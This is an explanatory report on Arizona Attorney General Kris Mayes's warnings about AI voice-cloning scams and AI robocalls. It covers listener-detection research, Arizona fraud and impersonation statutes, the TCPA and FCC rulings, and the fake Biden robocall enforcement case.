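# Kris Mayes on AI voice-cloning scams and AI robocalls as consumer protection matters

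## What has Kris Mayes told Arizonans about voice-cloning scams?

Kris Mayes, a Democrat, has been attorney general of Arizona since January 2023 and won a second term on November 3, 2026. The attorney general is the state's chief legal officer, whose job includes consumer protection. Her staff take complaints from the public, try to resolve them with the businesses involved, and enforce consumer laws such as the Arizona Consumer Fraud Act, which forbids deceptive or unfair practices in selling or advertising merchandise. Mayes called consumer protection her "number one priority" in her office's *Attorney General Mayes Partners with BBB to Protect Arizonans from Scams*, which announced a public education campaign in June 2025. Since 2023 she has used this role to warn about voice cloning, which uses AI to imitate a particular person's speech from a sample of their voice.

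### How the scam works

Most of her warnings concern the grandparent scam, in which a caller poses as a grandchild or other relative in trouble and asks for money at once. The scam is older than AI, but voice cloning lets the caller sound like the actual relative.

The scammer can take a sample of the relative's voice from clips on a social media account, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Warns Californians*, and the same accounts often supply personal details that make the story believable. In FOX 10 Phoenix's *Voice-cloning AI scams on the rise*, Subbarao Kambhampati, a computing professor at Arizona State University, said a passable imitation needs at least three seconds of audio and that better samples give better results. The scammer uploads the clip to a cloning website, types some words, and gets back a recording of them in the relative's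 voice.

Few of the companies that sell voice cloning do much to stop scammers from using it. Arshad (2026), in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping*, describes a March 2025 Consumer Reports assessment of six popular voice-cloning products. Four of the companies (ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo) asked users only to tick a box confirming that they had the legal right to clone the voice. Descript and Resemble AI had taken steps to make cloning without consent harder.

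When they call, some scammers spoof the caller ID so that the call appears to come from another number, and the victim's phone may then show the relative's name. Others don't spoof the number. Deborah Del Mastro, a mother in Martinez, California, whose case Arshad describes, answered a call from an unknown number one morning in May. A man told her that a Mexican drug cartel had kidnapped her 37-year-old daughter, and played what sounded like the daughter sobbing and apologizing. After the voice cut off, he asked whether anyone was with her, told her not to speak, and kept her moving for five hours while she wired $5,400 to Mexico from several locations. She learned the truth when she called her daughter, who had been at work all day.

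12News, a Phoenix television station, reported a similar experience from Nancy Cooke, an Arizona State University professor who studies how people and AI can work together. She recognized the voice as "exactly" her daughter's, and a man then kept her on the phone for four hours. A Walmart employee stopped her before she could transfer almost $1,000, and her daughter texted to say that she was fine. Jennifer DeStefano, a mother from Scottsdale, told a US Senate subcommittee in 2023 about her own encounter with a cloned voice, and local television covered her appearance. Gila Valley Central's *AG Mayes* (2026) covers a June 2026 town hall in Duncan, where Mayes said that someone had tried the fake-kidnapping call on an attorney in her office.

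In both of the longer accounts, the scammers seem to have used the cloned voice for only a few frightened sentences, and a human did the bargaining.

The scam ends with a payment the victim can't easily reverse, such as a wire transfer, gift cards, a person-to-person payment app, or cash put into a cryptocurrency machine. Mayes told an audience that money wired to another country is "really, really hard to trace and really, really hard to get back", according to InMaricopa's *'Don't get sucked in'* (2026).

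### The warnings, 2023 to 2026

The first alert, the Arizona Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Mayes Warns of the Danger of Artificial Intelligence Voice-Clone Scams*, is undated, but 12News said in its report on Cooke that Mayes had warned about these calls "back in June". That must mean June 2023, because Mayes took office in January 2023 and the report was online by May 2024. In the alert, Mayes said that scammers were using AI to mimic the voices of loved ones, and that such a call can easily push someone into rushing to send money. She advised people to be suspicious of any emergency call that asks for money right away and not to trust the voice. She told them to hang up and call the relative on a number they trust, and to consider agreeing on a word or phrase that only the relative would know. She also told them to watch for scare tactics and for requests to pay by gift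 card or payment app.

Mayes's interview with FOX 10 Phoenix seems to date from the same months. She told the station that her office was getting more and more calls about the scam, but gave no count. She also said that cloning combined with spoofing made these frauds "even more dangerous".

By the end of 2024, Mayes was discussing voice cloning alongside other scams. Gila Valley Central's *Scammers going high-tech, Mayes says seniors need to take extra precautions* (2024) describes her December 3 visit to a senior center in Safford. She spoke about romance scams and about older people who put their life savings into a cryptocurrency machine while the scammer was still on the phone. For cloned voices, she turned the code word from the 2023 alert into a question a nervous person could ask, "What's our password, honey?"

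The June 2025 campaign, a joint project with the Better Business Bureau, consisted of short videos. Hoodline's *Arizona Attorney General and BBB Issue Warning on AI Voice Cloning Scams* (2025) places the one on voice cloning at the end of July. The accompanying release, the Arizona Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Mayes and the Better Business Bureau Fight AI Scams*, adds celebrities and elected officials to the list of people a scammer might imitate, giving the example of a trusted celebrity endorsing a fake charity. It also has two new tips, which are not to answer calls from unknown numbers and to try another family member or a friend if you can't reach the relative. The first tip doesn't help against a spoofed call, which shows a familiar number. The release also cites reports of parents who heard their child's cloned voice claim to be hurt in a car accident or in need of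 bail. The California warning contains the same example in nearly the same words, so the example is weak evidence of what Arizonans had reported.

Mayes held another town hall at Maricopa City Hall on February 27, 2026. The city's vice mayor had invited her after someone close to him lost $5,000 to a scam. She argued that the best way to stop fraud is "on the front end, through education", because stolen money is so rarely recovered.

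A few days later, the Arizona Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Mayes Recovers $4 Million for Arizona Consumers* (2026), which opened National Consumer Protection Week in March, covered deepfakes (realistic fake images and videos made with AI) and AI-written phishing messages as well as cloned voices. She pointed out that bad spelling no longer gives a scam email away. At Duncan in June, she raised the possibility of suing social media and telecom companies. In November 2026 she issued her office's *Attorney General Mayes Alerts Arizona Veterans to 10 Scams Targeting Military Benefits*, whose title groups the scams by target rather than by technology.

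Mayes warned about more threats over these three years, but her main advice hardly changed. In the 2023 alert, the 2025 video and the 2026 release, she told people to hang up and call back on a known number, and suggested a family code word.

### Does the advice hold up?

Mayes's instruction not to trust the voice has good experimental support. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024) recorded 220 American speakers and cloned each voice from only two short recordings, using ElevenLabs' instant cloning tool. They then ran two experiments with 604 listeners recruited online.

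In one experiment, 304 people heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. When both clips were real recordings of one person, the median listener answered "same" every time. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of that person's voice, the median listener still answered "same" 83% of the time. That fell to 11% for real clips of two different people with similar voices, so listeners were not just answering "same" to everything. The other 300 people heard single clips and labeled each one real or AI-generated. They correctly labeled 67% of the real voices and 61% of the clones, where guessing would give 50%. About one listener in five did no better than chance on the clones.

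People might detect clones better or worse on a real phone call than in these experiments. The listeners heard strangers' voices, and a mother may well know her daughter's voice better than any of them knew the voices they heard. But the listeners were calm and attentive, and those judging real against fake knew that fakes were coming. Barrington and colleagues think that people in everyday situations may pay less attention and so be easier to fool. The listener's age made no significant difference in either experiment, so the results give no reason to think older people are worse at detecting clones, although the average listener was only 35.

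Practice does not seem to help people much in detecting fake speech. In an earlier study by Kimberly Mai and colleagues, described in the science magazine Nautilus, fake speech fooled people about 27% of the time, and hearing examples of fakes beforehand improved their detection by less than 4%. Queen Mary University of London's *AI voices are now indistinguishable from real human voices* summarizes newer research, which found that voice clones can sound as realistic as human recordings. So Mayes is right not to teach people what a clone sounds like. One tip in her March 2026 release, "trust your instincts", needs more care, because a feeling that something is off is a good reason to stop, but a good clone may not cause that feeling.

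Barrington and colleagues found that listeners judged longer clips and unscripted speech more accurately, so they suggest asking the caller open-ended questions to prolong the conversation. The unscripted answers might expose a clone. This would have done little for Del Mastro, who heard a burst of crying and then had only the man to talk to. It also keeps a frightened person on the line with someone skilled at frightening people, so hanging up looks like the better rule.

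Calling back works because it doesn't depend on anyone telling a real voice from a clone by ear. Spoofing changes the number shown on an incoming call but doesn't redirect outgoing calls, so a parent who dials the daughter's real number should reach her. Barrington and colleagues did not test calling back or code words, and the support for both comes from reasoning and from cases. The cases favor contact with the real person. A text from her daughter reassured Cooke, and a call to Del Mastro's daughter ended Del Mastro's ordeal. The cases also show that calling back is hard, because the caller tries above all to keep the victim on the line, and a parent who believes the story may think that hanging up will get the child killed.

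A code word has the advantage here because the victim can ask for it without ending the call, even when the relative's phone is off. But the family has to agree on it beforehand, remember it in a panic and keep it off the internet. If the cloned voice is only a recording, the scammer will make some excuse for why the relative can't answer, and that excuse should count as a wrong answer. Mayes's version in Safford covers this case, since she told people to put the question to the cloned voice "or whoever it is".

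### What the figures count

Mayes often cites numbers alongside these warnings, but hardly any of them measure voice cloning. Her office received nearly 21,000 consumer complaints in 2025, down from almost 22,000 the year before, according to Regulatory Oversight's *Arizona AG and BBB Launch Educational Campaign on Modern Consumer Scams* (2025). The small fall doesn't show whether AI scams rose or fell, because the office's published list of top complaints has no category for them. Car sales, repairs and rentals came first in 2025. Internet scams came second, and the Arizona Attorney General's Office mentions AI under that heading, but a cloned-voice call would fit just as well under telemarketing and phone scams, which came fourth.

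The headline about the $4 million that the office recovered in 2025 also mentions the threat of AI scams, but the office recovered the money by working with consumers and businesses to resolve complaints. That method suits a car dealer with an address and a reputation, but it is hard to see how it could reach a stranger who has collected a wire transfer abroad.

Mayes has also said at her town halls that Arizona has the highest rate of elder fraud in the country, with 289 cases per 100,000 older residents. InMaricopa attributes the figure to the Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), the FBI's office for reports of online crime. The figure is from 2023 and covers all types of elder fraud. Gila Valley Central reported it without the year when Mayes used it in Duncan in June 2026.

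More recent figures show that Arizona has a serious fraud problem. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists $631 million in losses reported by Arizonans, up from roughly $392 million in 2024. People aged 60 and over accounted for $344 million of the 2025 total. They filed 9,834 complaints, more than in any other state except California, Florida and Texas, which all have far more people.

The same report comes closest to an official national count of AI fraud, with 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses in 2025. That is about 2% of all complaints to IC3 and 4% of all losses. Most of the money, $632 million, went to investment scams, in which criminals use AI to hold thousands of conversations at once or to fake a celebrity's endorsement. "Distress" scams, the FBI's term for calls that imitate a loved one in trouble, accounted for just over $5 million. Mayes describes this kind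 of call most often, but it makes up less than 1% of Americans' reported losses from AI-related fraud.

The true share could be much larger. The FBI labels a complaint "AI related" when it mentions AI, so a report from a grandmother who never suspects a cloned voice isn't counted. The rule can also overcount, since a complaint about a bogus "AI trading" product would presumably qualify even if the swindlers used no AI. The FBI does not break the AI complaints down by state, and its comparison tables for older victims show no AI figures for 2023 or 2024, so there is neither an Arizona figure nor a trend over time. Many victims also never report. Arshad cites a survey by Gallup and the Stop Scams Alliance that put American losses to scams of all kinds in 2025 at roughly $68 billion, more than three times what IC3 recorded. In that survey, 12% of the scams involved AI or a deepfake, though that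 share also depends on victims recognizing what they heard.

Mayes has taken her campaign mainly to senior centers, although Gallup found no difference by age in how often people fall victim. The case for going there is that older victims lose more money. People over 60 who complained to the FBI in 2025 lost $38,500 on average, compared with $20,699 for complainants of all ages. They filed 14% of the AI-related complaints and bore 39% of the losses.

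## Which Arizona laws apply to a scam that uses a cloned voice?

Suppose a woman in Mesa answers a call from a scammer using a clone of her grandson's voice. The supposed grandson is crying and says he has crashed a car and needs $5,000 for bail. Then a man comes on the line to explain how to pay. She buys gift cards at a supermarket and reads him the numbers over the phone.

Two Arizona laws are most relevant to this invented case. Under the Arizona Consumer Fraud Act, the attorney general can sue the man in civil court to try to make him pay. Under the criminal impersonation statute, which the legislature extended to computer-generated voices in 2025, a prosecutor can try to send him to prison but has to prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. Federal law may also apply, including the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA), which restricts calls made with an artificial or prerecorded voice.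 Each Arizona law contains a phrase that may not fit what the man did. These doubts come from the wording of the statutes, not from Mayes.

### What the Consumer Fraud Act forbids

The Act's main prohibition, in the Arizona Legislature's *44-1522. Unlawful practices; intended interpretation of provisions*, covers deception, false promises, misrepresentation and unfair practices "in connection with the sale or advertisement of any merchandise". It applies even if no one was misled or harmed, so the attorney general can act before a victim loses money.

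The Arizona Legislature's *44-1521. Definitions* gives its key terms broad meanings. Merchandise includes objects, goods, intangibles, real estate and services. A sale includes an offer or an attempt to sell. An advertisement can be spoken, and includes any solicitation meant to get someone to take on an obligation or acquire an interest in merchandise.

After an investigation, the attorney general can ask a court for an injunction to stop the practice. The Arizona Legislature's *44-1528. Remedies; injunction; other reliefs; receiver* also lets the court order the defendant to repay victims, hand over profits to the state, and stay out of a particular trade. If the defendant seems about to hide assets or leave Arizona, the attorney general can, without warning the defendant, ask the court to put a receiver in control of those assets.

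The Arizona Legislature's *44-1531. Violations; civil penalties* adds a penalty of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. A violation is wilful if the person knew, or should have known, that the Act forbids the conduct. Someone who clones a young man's voice to get money out of his grandmother could hardly claim not to have known. If a court treated the Mesa call as one violation, the scammer would owe up to $10,000 on top of the $5,000 he took.

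The woman could sue too. The Arizona Supreme Court recognized private claims under the Act in 1974, according to a summary of the case law by the securities lawyer Robert D. Mitchell. She would have to prove more than the attorney general does, including that she relied on the lie and lost money as a result. She would have one year to sue from when she discovered the fraud or reasonably could have.

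### Did the caller sell anything?

The Act covers a lie only if it was told "in connection with the sale or advertisement of any merchandise". The man in the example wanted bail money and had nothing for sale.

One way around this is to treat bail as a service. If the man posed as a lawyer or a bail bond agent and named his fee, he offered to sell a service, even though no such service existed. That argument seems sound, but it depends on what the caller says. A caller who poses as a grandson and just begs for money isn't offering to sell anything, and neither is one who poses as a kidnapper and demands a ransom.

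The gift cards could also be treated as the merchandise. The supermarket sold them to the woman, a gift card is presumably a good or an intangible, and she bought the cards only because of the lie. The Act does not expressly require the liar to be the seller. But the supermarket dealt honestly with her, and she got what she paid for. Under this reading, the merchandise requirement would also exclude very little. It would cover even a victim who paid by wire, because a company that wires money sells a service.

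Arizona's courts have not clearly settled the point. Mitchell's summary shows that they read the Act broadly because its purpose is to protect consumers. The defendant need not be a merchant, but the case must involve merchandise. Courts have treated a real estate partnership, the rights to a liquor license, a venture capital agreement and a franchise as merchandise. In 1995 an appeals court refused to extend the term to the sale of a business entity. In all of these cases somebody offered something in return for money, and none of the cases Mitchell lists involves a bare plea for help.

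The Act also lets courts use interpretations of federal consumer law as a guide. The main federal ban on deceptive practices covers commerce in general, which might encourage a judge to read "in connection with" broadly, but the judge still couldn't ignore the rest of the phrase.

The Act, Mayes's main civil statute, fits much better when the cloned voice is selling something. A fake celebrity who promotes an investment is plainly advertising, and Mitchell notes that the Arizona Supreme Court accepted in 1983 that securities fraud can also be consumer fraud. Investment scams are the costliest kind of AI fraud in the FBI's figures, but Mayes warns most often about calls from imitated relatives, which the Act fits less well.

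### The 2025 law on computer-generated voices

The criminal law applies whether or not the scam involves merchandise. Even before 2025, anyone who assumed a false identity to defraud someone committed criminal impersonation, a class 6 felony, Arizona's lowest class of felony. The Arizona Legislature's *fraudulent voice recordings* (SB 1295, 2025) extended the crime to anyone who tries to defraud people with a "computer generated voice recording" of someone else, or with a computer-made image or video. To "defraud" means to make a false representation, or leave out something material, to deceive another person and gain a benefit. The man in the example did this when he used a fake grandson's voice to get $5,000. Because the crime depends on his intent, he would have committed it even if the woman had hung up.

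The new form of the crime is a class 5 felony, one step more serious than class 6. Paulsen's (2025) fiscal analysis of the bill, *fraudulent voice recordings*, gives a prison range of six months to two and a half years for class 5, with a presumptive sentence (the usual starting point) of a year and a half. For class 6, the range is four months to two years, with a presumptive sentence of one year. Either class can carry up to three years of probation. The ranges are so close that Paulsen expected hardly any effect on prison costs.

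SB 1295 therefore added about six months to the likely sentence for something that was already a crime, and made it harder to argue that a cloned voice falls outside the statute. A prosecutor who caught the man would probably also want a heavier charge. In April 2026 Mayes's office obtained an indictment for "fraudulent schemes and artifices", a class 2 felony, against a man accused of stealing his clients' retirement funds (Arizona Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Mayes Announces Indictment for Fraud Scheme Involving Forged Financial Statements*, 2026). That case did not involve cloned voices, but a jury could presumably convict a cloned-voice scammer of the same crime.

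The 2025 law exempts comedy, parody, artistic expression and criticism, as well as cases where a reasonable listener or viewer would clearly recognize digital manipulation. A scammer who used a crude clone could try to rely on the second exemption, even if a frightened woman with poor hearing believed the voice. The Consumer Fraud Act is stricter, since courts applying it ask whether a statement would mislead the "least sophisticated" reader.

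### How the bill passed

Senator John Kavanagh, a Republican from Fountain Hills, had tried the year before with SB 1078. The Arizona Legislature's *fraudulent voice recordings*, the bill's first version, would have made it a felony to pass off a recording as someone's live voice, even without proof of fraud or computer use. The Senate changed the bill to cover computer-generated media used with intent to defraud or harass, and approved it 26–2 in February 2024.

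Fischer (2024), in *Arizona lawmakers want truth in advertising*, reports that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Arizona backed SB 1078, even though its lobbyist thought a new law on deepfakes of election candidates was unconstitutional. The lobbyist said the First Amendment protects even false speech, but she accepted that the state could punish fraud.

The House passed it 56–0 on May 15, 2024. Courthouse News' *Arizona House votes to regulate deepfakes* reports that Representative David Cook told colleagues about a mother who had received a call the week before with a fake recording of her daughter's voice. Strange men then demanded money for the girl, who was safe at school. But the House had amended the bill to add the parody exception and the definition of "defraud", and to reduce the older forms of criminal impersonation to misdemeanors. The amended version needed another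 Senate vote and never got one. LegiScan's *Roll Call* (2024) lists the bill as dead, with its return to the Senate as the last action.

Kavanagh introduced nearly the same text in 2025 as SB 1295. A Senate committee restored the felony penalty for the older forms, and the full Senate passed the bill 18–11 in February. The House then removed the words about intent to harass, according to the Arizona State Senate's *Fact Sheet for S.B. 1295*, and passed the bill 40–17 on May 5. The Senate approved the final version 20–6, according to the Arizona House of Representatives' *SB 1295*, and Governor Katie Hobbs signed it on May 13, 2025.

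Without the harassment wording, a man who uses a clone of a child's voice only to terrify his former wife does not commit the new felony, unless a court decides he gained some "benefit" from it. The official summaries give no reason why the House removed those words, or why a bill that had passed the House unanimously in 2024 drew 17 votes against a year later. They don't mention Mayes, and searches turned up no public position from her on either bill.

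### Is a live imitation a "recording"?

A scammer who types out the grandson's lines and plays the result has clearly used a computer-generated voice recording. But software can also make a scammer sound like the grandson as he speaks into a microphone, which lets him answer the woman's questions.

The statute does not define "recording". The word ordinarily means something a person can play back, and a live conversion may leave nothing to play. The first version of SB 1078 gives this narrow reading some support because it treated a "live voice" and a "recording" as opposites, though lawmakers dropped that wording long before SB 1295. The Arizona Legislature's *16-1023. Digital impersonation of candidate or other person; relief; applicability; definitions*, a 2024 law that lets people sue for a court declaration that a fake is not them, uses broader language that covers a voice "simulated"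 with AI.

A prosecutor could reply that conversion software has to hold each fragment of speech in memory before passing it on, and that each fragment is a very short recording. The law's purpose also supports this reading, because Cook and his colleagues wanted to stop fake-kidnapping calls, and it makes no difference to the mother whether the scammer typed the words or spoke them.

The narrow reading is closer to the word's ordinary meaning, but adopting it would make little difference to the sentence. A man who uses live conversion to pose as a grandson has still assumed a false identity with intent to defraud, so he would face the class 6 felony, with a presumptive sentence six months shorter.

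### Who can bring a case, and against whom

The attorney general enforces the Consumer Fraud Act for the state and can authorize a county attorney's staff to help if the county attorney asks. County attorneys can bring criminal cases, and so can the attorney general's Criminal Division, which has used a state grand jury to bring fraud charges. Federal prosecutors in Arizona can charge the same people under federal law.

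When prosecutors do catch someone in this kind of fraud, it is often the person who collects or moves the money. Mayes's office convicted a California man who spent two years passing money from romance scam victims to partners in Africa. One of the two older Arizonans in the case had sent him more than $367,000. He received four years in prison for crimes that included money laundering and theft, according to the Arizona Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Mayes Announces Sentencing of Man Involved in Romance Scam* (2024).

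Federal prosecutors charged a Florida man as the courier in another scheme, in which a caller posed as a former US Attorney and told an older woman in Phoenix to buy gold. He came to collect $600,000 worth of gold, according to *Florida Man Arrested After Traveling to Arizona*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Arizona. WPLG's *Miami fraudster flew to Phoenix to scam seniors, authorities say* (2026) covers the similar arrest of a man on his third trip to Phoenix.

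The woman in Mesa read out some numbers rather than handing anything to a courier, and a scammer can use or resell numbers from anywhere. If the man was abroad, Mayes would first have to identify him, and a civil judgment from an Arizona court would be worth little unless he had assets the court could reach. To put him on trial, prosecutors would need the federal government to request his extradition and the other country to agree. Subbarao Kambhampati, the Arizona State University professor, told Courthouse News that enforcement would be hard when fakes come from outside Arizona or the United States, though he expected it to succeed in "a few cases".

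Searches turned up no Arizona civil or criminal case over a cloned voice. There may still be one, since a guilty plea in a county court can easily go unreported. Prosecutors also have little reason to allege that a voice was cloned. Victims seldom record these calls, so cloning would be hard to prove, and charges such as theft and money laundering don't require that proof.

There are cases over cloned voices outside Arizona. Miller (2026), in *3 accused of using AI to impersonate CEOs in $129M fraud scheme*, reports the indictment of three people for allegedly using deepfakes and voice cloning to pose as corporate executives and attorneys. Investigators are far more likely to pursue a $129 million fraud across borders than a $5,000 gift card loss.

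## How did Mayes and other attorneys general respond to AI-generated robocalls?

Under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA), a call can be illegal even if the caller isn't selling anything or lying. Congress passed the Act in 1991 after finding that people considered recorded calls a nuisance and an invasion of privacy, regardless of who made them. The Act bans the use of an "artificial or prerecorded voice" in calls to homes and cell phones unless the person called agreed beforehand, the call is an emergency, or the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has exempted that type of call. A person who calls and speaks live doesn't need this permission. The Act doesn't define "artificial", but this made little difference until software could hold a conversation.

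### Could an AI voice count as a live agent?

In November 2023 the FCC asked the public how the Act should apply to such software. According to the FCC's *Notice of Inquiry* (2023), the ban already covered AI that generates human voices, and voice cloning appeared to fall under it. But the agency also asked whether it should consider that an AI might do the job of a live agent.

One argument for treating such an AI as a live agent was that Congress had restricted recorded calls more than live ones because it considered them a greater nuisance, and an AI that answers questions and stops calling when asked is less of a nuisance than a recording. But the same AI would let a company phone thousands of people at once without paying anyone to talk to them. If the AI counted as a live agent, the company wouldn't need their consent either.

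In a short reply to the FCC in January 2024, Mayes and 25 other state attorneys general, Republicans and Democrats, argued that any AI-generated human voice is an "artificial voice", so businesses that use one must follow the TCPA's consent rules. They worried that the FCC's question could itself serve as a "stamp of approval" for unscrupulous businesses, which would flood people with calls and then claim that their software was as good as a live agent.

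They also pointed out that the FCC had already rejected a similar argument about soundboard technology, which lets a live agent listen to a call and answer with prerecorded clips. Companies that used it had argued that this amounted to a conversation between two people. In 2020 the FCC replied that the TCPA has no exception for the "functional equivalent" of a live call, and found that the companies had not shown that soundboards worked as well as live agents. A good conversational AI might work as well as a live agent, but the TCPA would still have no exception for it. It would also be odd to treat AI calls more leniently than soundboard calls, which at least have a human listening.

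In *Attorney General Mayes Urges FCC to Regulate Usage of Artificial Intelligence*, from the Arizona Attorney General's Office, Mayes said that AI should not "blur the lines between human and automated interactions in marketing calls". She wanted companies to use it "transparently" and to follow the same rules that apply to other marketing calls. Her statement and the joint comment are about telemarketers, and neither mentions cloned voices.

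The FCC answered on February 8, 2024. Its *Declaratory Ruling* (2024) treats cloned and other AI-generated voices as "artificial" because "a person is not speaking them". The agency also ruled out any exception for software claimed to match a live agent, and cited the attorneys general on that point. Their influence on the rest of the ruling is harder to judge, because the FCC had leaned from the start toward treating AI voices as artificial, the telephone industry's trade group had also asked for that reading, and no commenter opposed it.

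The ruling requires callers who use AI voices to get consent first and to identify who is responsible for the call. Telemarketers must get that consent in writing and give people a way to stop further calls. But the ruling doesn't require anyone to disclose that the voice is AI, which seems to be part of using AI voices "transparently".

### The fake Biden calls

On January 21, 2024, while the FCC was considering the comments, thousands of people in New Hampshire received a robocall in a cloned voice resembling President Joe Biden's. The call came two days before the state's presidential primary and told likely Democratic voters to "save your vote for the November election", although voting in the primary does not stop anyone from voting in November.

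The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) describes how Steve Kramer, a political consultant, organized the calls. Kramer wrote a script that included "malarkey", a favorite word of Biden's, and sent it on Saturday morning to an acquaintance, a street magician who knew how to use AI. The magician used ElevenLabs' software to make two versions and emailed them back the same day. Kramer's father paid the magician $150.

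Kramer then wanted to spoof a number with a New Hampshire area code because people are more likely to answer a local call. He chose the number of Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state Democratic Party who was running a campaign to get people to write in Biden's name. The calls therefore appeared to come from someone who wanted the opposite of what the message urged.

He hired Voice Broadcasting, a company that plays recorded messages to lists of phone numbers. It used the equipment of an affiliated company, Life Corporation, and had placed 9,581 calls by 7:12 that evening. Life passed calls to Lingo Telecom, a voice provider, which put them onto the public telephone network. Under a system called STIR/SHAKEN, a provider grades each call by how confident it is that the caller has the right to use the number displayed. Lingo gave some of the spoofed calls an A, the highest grade.

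Sullivan complained when she learned that her number was appearing on other people's phones. Her complaint led to an investigation by the Anti-Robocall Multistate Litigation Task Force, according to Regulatory Oversight. Attorneys general formed the task force in 2022, the year before Mayes took office, to investigate and sue companies responsible for large volumes of illegal robocalls. Its 51 members represent every state and the District of Columbia, and the attorneys general of Indiana, North Carolina and Ohio lead it.

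On February 6 the task force sent a warning letter to Life Corporation, its owner and its executives, telling them to stop any unlawful calls at once. It warned that they might otherwise be violating the TCPA, the Truth in Caller ID Act (a federal law against harmful spoofing) and state consumer protection laws. In *Attorney General Mayes Issues Bipartisan Warning to Suspected Election Scam AI Robocallers*, from the Arizona Attorney General's Office, Mayes said that using AI to impersonate the president and lie to voters was "beyond unacceptable". New Hampshire's attorney general also ordered Life to stop that day, and the FCC sent a similar order to Lingo.

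The letter came only 16 days after the calls but carried no penalty. Penalties came later, from the FCC and a lawsuit by voters.

### What happened to Kramer and the companies

In September 2024 the FCC fined Kramer $6 million. Lingo had agreed a month earlier to pay $1 million and tighten its procedures, after the agency proposed a $2 million penalty. Neither case relied on the new ruling about AI voices. According to Inside Global Tech's *FCC Fines Political Consultant $6 Million for AI-Based Deepfake Robocalls* (2024), the FCC did not accuse Kramer or Lingo of violating the TCPA's robocall restrictions. It penalized Kramer for spoofing Sullivan's number and Lingo for vouching for it. Kramer could have owed the same fine if he had hired a human impressionist, although the FCC said a cloned voice can be further evidence of a spoofer's intent to cause harm.

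New Hampshire also prosecuted Kramer, who admitted to organizing the calls. He told the jury he wanted to warn the country about AI, and argued that the state's voter suppression law didn't apply because the primary was only a straw poll that the Democratic National Committee had not sanctioned. In June 2025 the jury acquitted him of 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 counts of impersonating a candidate, according to NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). The acquittal did not cancel the FCC's fine, which was based on a different law.

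The TCPA did play a part in a civil suit brought by the League of Women Voters and three people who had received the call at home. Life and Voice Broadcasting asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that they had not "initiated" the calls and that political robocalls to landlines don't need consent. The judge refused in March 2025, reasoning in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Order* (2025) that companies that don't initiate a call can still be liable if they are deeply involved in it or knowingly let a client use their system for illegal calls. He did not decide whether the political exemption applied, because even exempt calls must offer a working way to opt out, and this message had told people to call Sullivan.

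Neither company disputed that a cloned voice is artificial, so the judge never had to rule on that. Both companies and Lingo settled two months later. Kramer never appeared in court, and in November 2025 the judge entered a default judgment against him on every claim, including the one under the TCPA. The judgment bans him from running similar robocalls anywhere in the country and awards each of the three voters $7,500. Because nobody argued the other side, the judgment is a weak precedent on AI voices.

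Kramer told reporters that he would not pay the voters, and he has also refused to pay the FCC, according to Insurance Journal (2025). After Lingo settled, the task force sent it a "second and final" warning in April 2025 over other suspected illegal calls, according to the National Law Review's *Second and Final Notice Letter* (2025).

### How firm is the FCC's ruling?

In August 2024 the FCC proposed rules closer to the transparency Mayes had called for. *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers From Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) would require callers to disclose at the start of a call that they were using an AI-generated voice. The FCC was still working on AI rules when Donald Trump was elected president that November. By December 2025 the agency had not adopted the disclosure requirement, and Insurance Journal reported signs that it was moving toward looser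 regulation.

The Supreme Court has also given the FCC's interpretations less force. *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson*, decided in June 2025, was about junk faxes, which the TCPA also restricts. A chiropractic practice had sued a medical supplier, and the lower courts had considered themselves bound by an FCC ruling that the Act does not cover faxes received through an online service. The Supreme Court held 6–3 that a district court in such a case must decide for itself what the Act means, giving the FCC's view appropriate respect but not being required to follow it.

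A company sued over an AI voice can therefore ask the judge to ignore the February 2024 ruling. It would probably lose on the main point, because "artificial voice" is a natural description of a voice that software produces. In 2023, the federal appeals court that covers Arizona described an artificial voice as including a human-sounding voice "originated by artificial intelligence". That case was about text messages, so the remark doesn't bind later courts, but it would help Mayes.

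The test for who "initiates" a call looks more vulnerable. The New Hampshire judge took it from FCC rulings of 2013 and 2015, and he ruled three months before the Supreme Court's decision. Another judge could now read the word more narrowly, making it easier for companies like Life to avoid liability.

The decision could also help Mayes. If the FCC reversed its position and decided that a conversational AI is equivalent to a live agent, a court wouldn't have to accept that interpretation either. The attorneys general could repeat the argument from their 2024 comment in court. A formal exemption would be harder for them to challenge, because the Act expressly gives the FCC the power to exempt some calls.

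### Does the TCPA cover a single call to one family?

The TCPA's ban on artificial voices applies even to a single call. The FCC also had family scams in mind, writing in its ruling that a clone can convince someone that a relative "wants or needs them to take some action". So a scammer who plays a recording of a fake grandson to one woman in Mesa has violated the Act, even if he dials the number himself. Under the soundboard ruling, coming on the line afterward to discuss payment does not excuse the recording.

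The ruling left exemptions for some non-commercial calls in place, as the law firm Cooley explained in *FCC* (2024). But a caller who uses an artificial voice must still say who is really responsible for the call, so claiming that he wasn't selling anything wouldn't help a scammer who begged for bail money.

The law is less clear if the scammer converts his own voice live. The FCC called cloned voices artificial because no person is speaking them, but in this case the scammer is speaking. In 2023 the agency asked whether such voices should always count as artificial, and it raised the concern that a strict rule could affect people with disabilities who use similar software to speak. Its ruling does not directly resolve the question. It covers technology that makes a real person appear to be speaking on the call, which describes the fake grandson call well. "Artificial" also describes the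 call better than "recording", the word in Arizona's criminal law, because the woman hears a synthetic voice even if the scammer is speaking live.

If the woman could find the scammer, she could sue him under the TCPA for $500 or her actual loss, whichever is greater, and a judge could triple the award if the scammer broke the law knowingly. The award for a $5,000 loss could reach $15,000 if the court accepted that the illegal call caused the loss. Mayes would have a harder time suing over the same call. The TCPA lets a state attorney general sue over a "pattern or practice" of illegal calls to the state's residents, so Mayes would need evidence that the scammer had called other Arizonans too.

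The law against spoofing can also apply to a single call, but some scammers who pose as relatives, perhaps including Deborah Del Mastro's caller, don't spoof their number.

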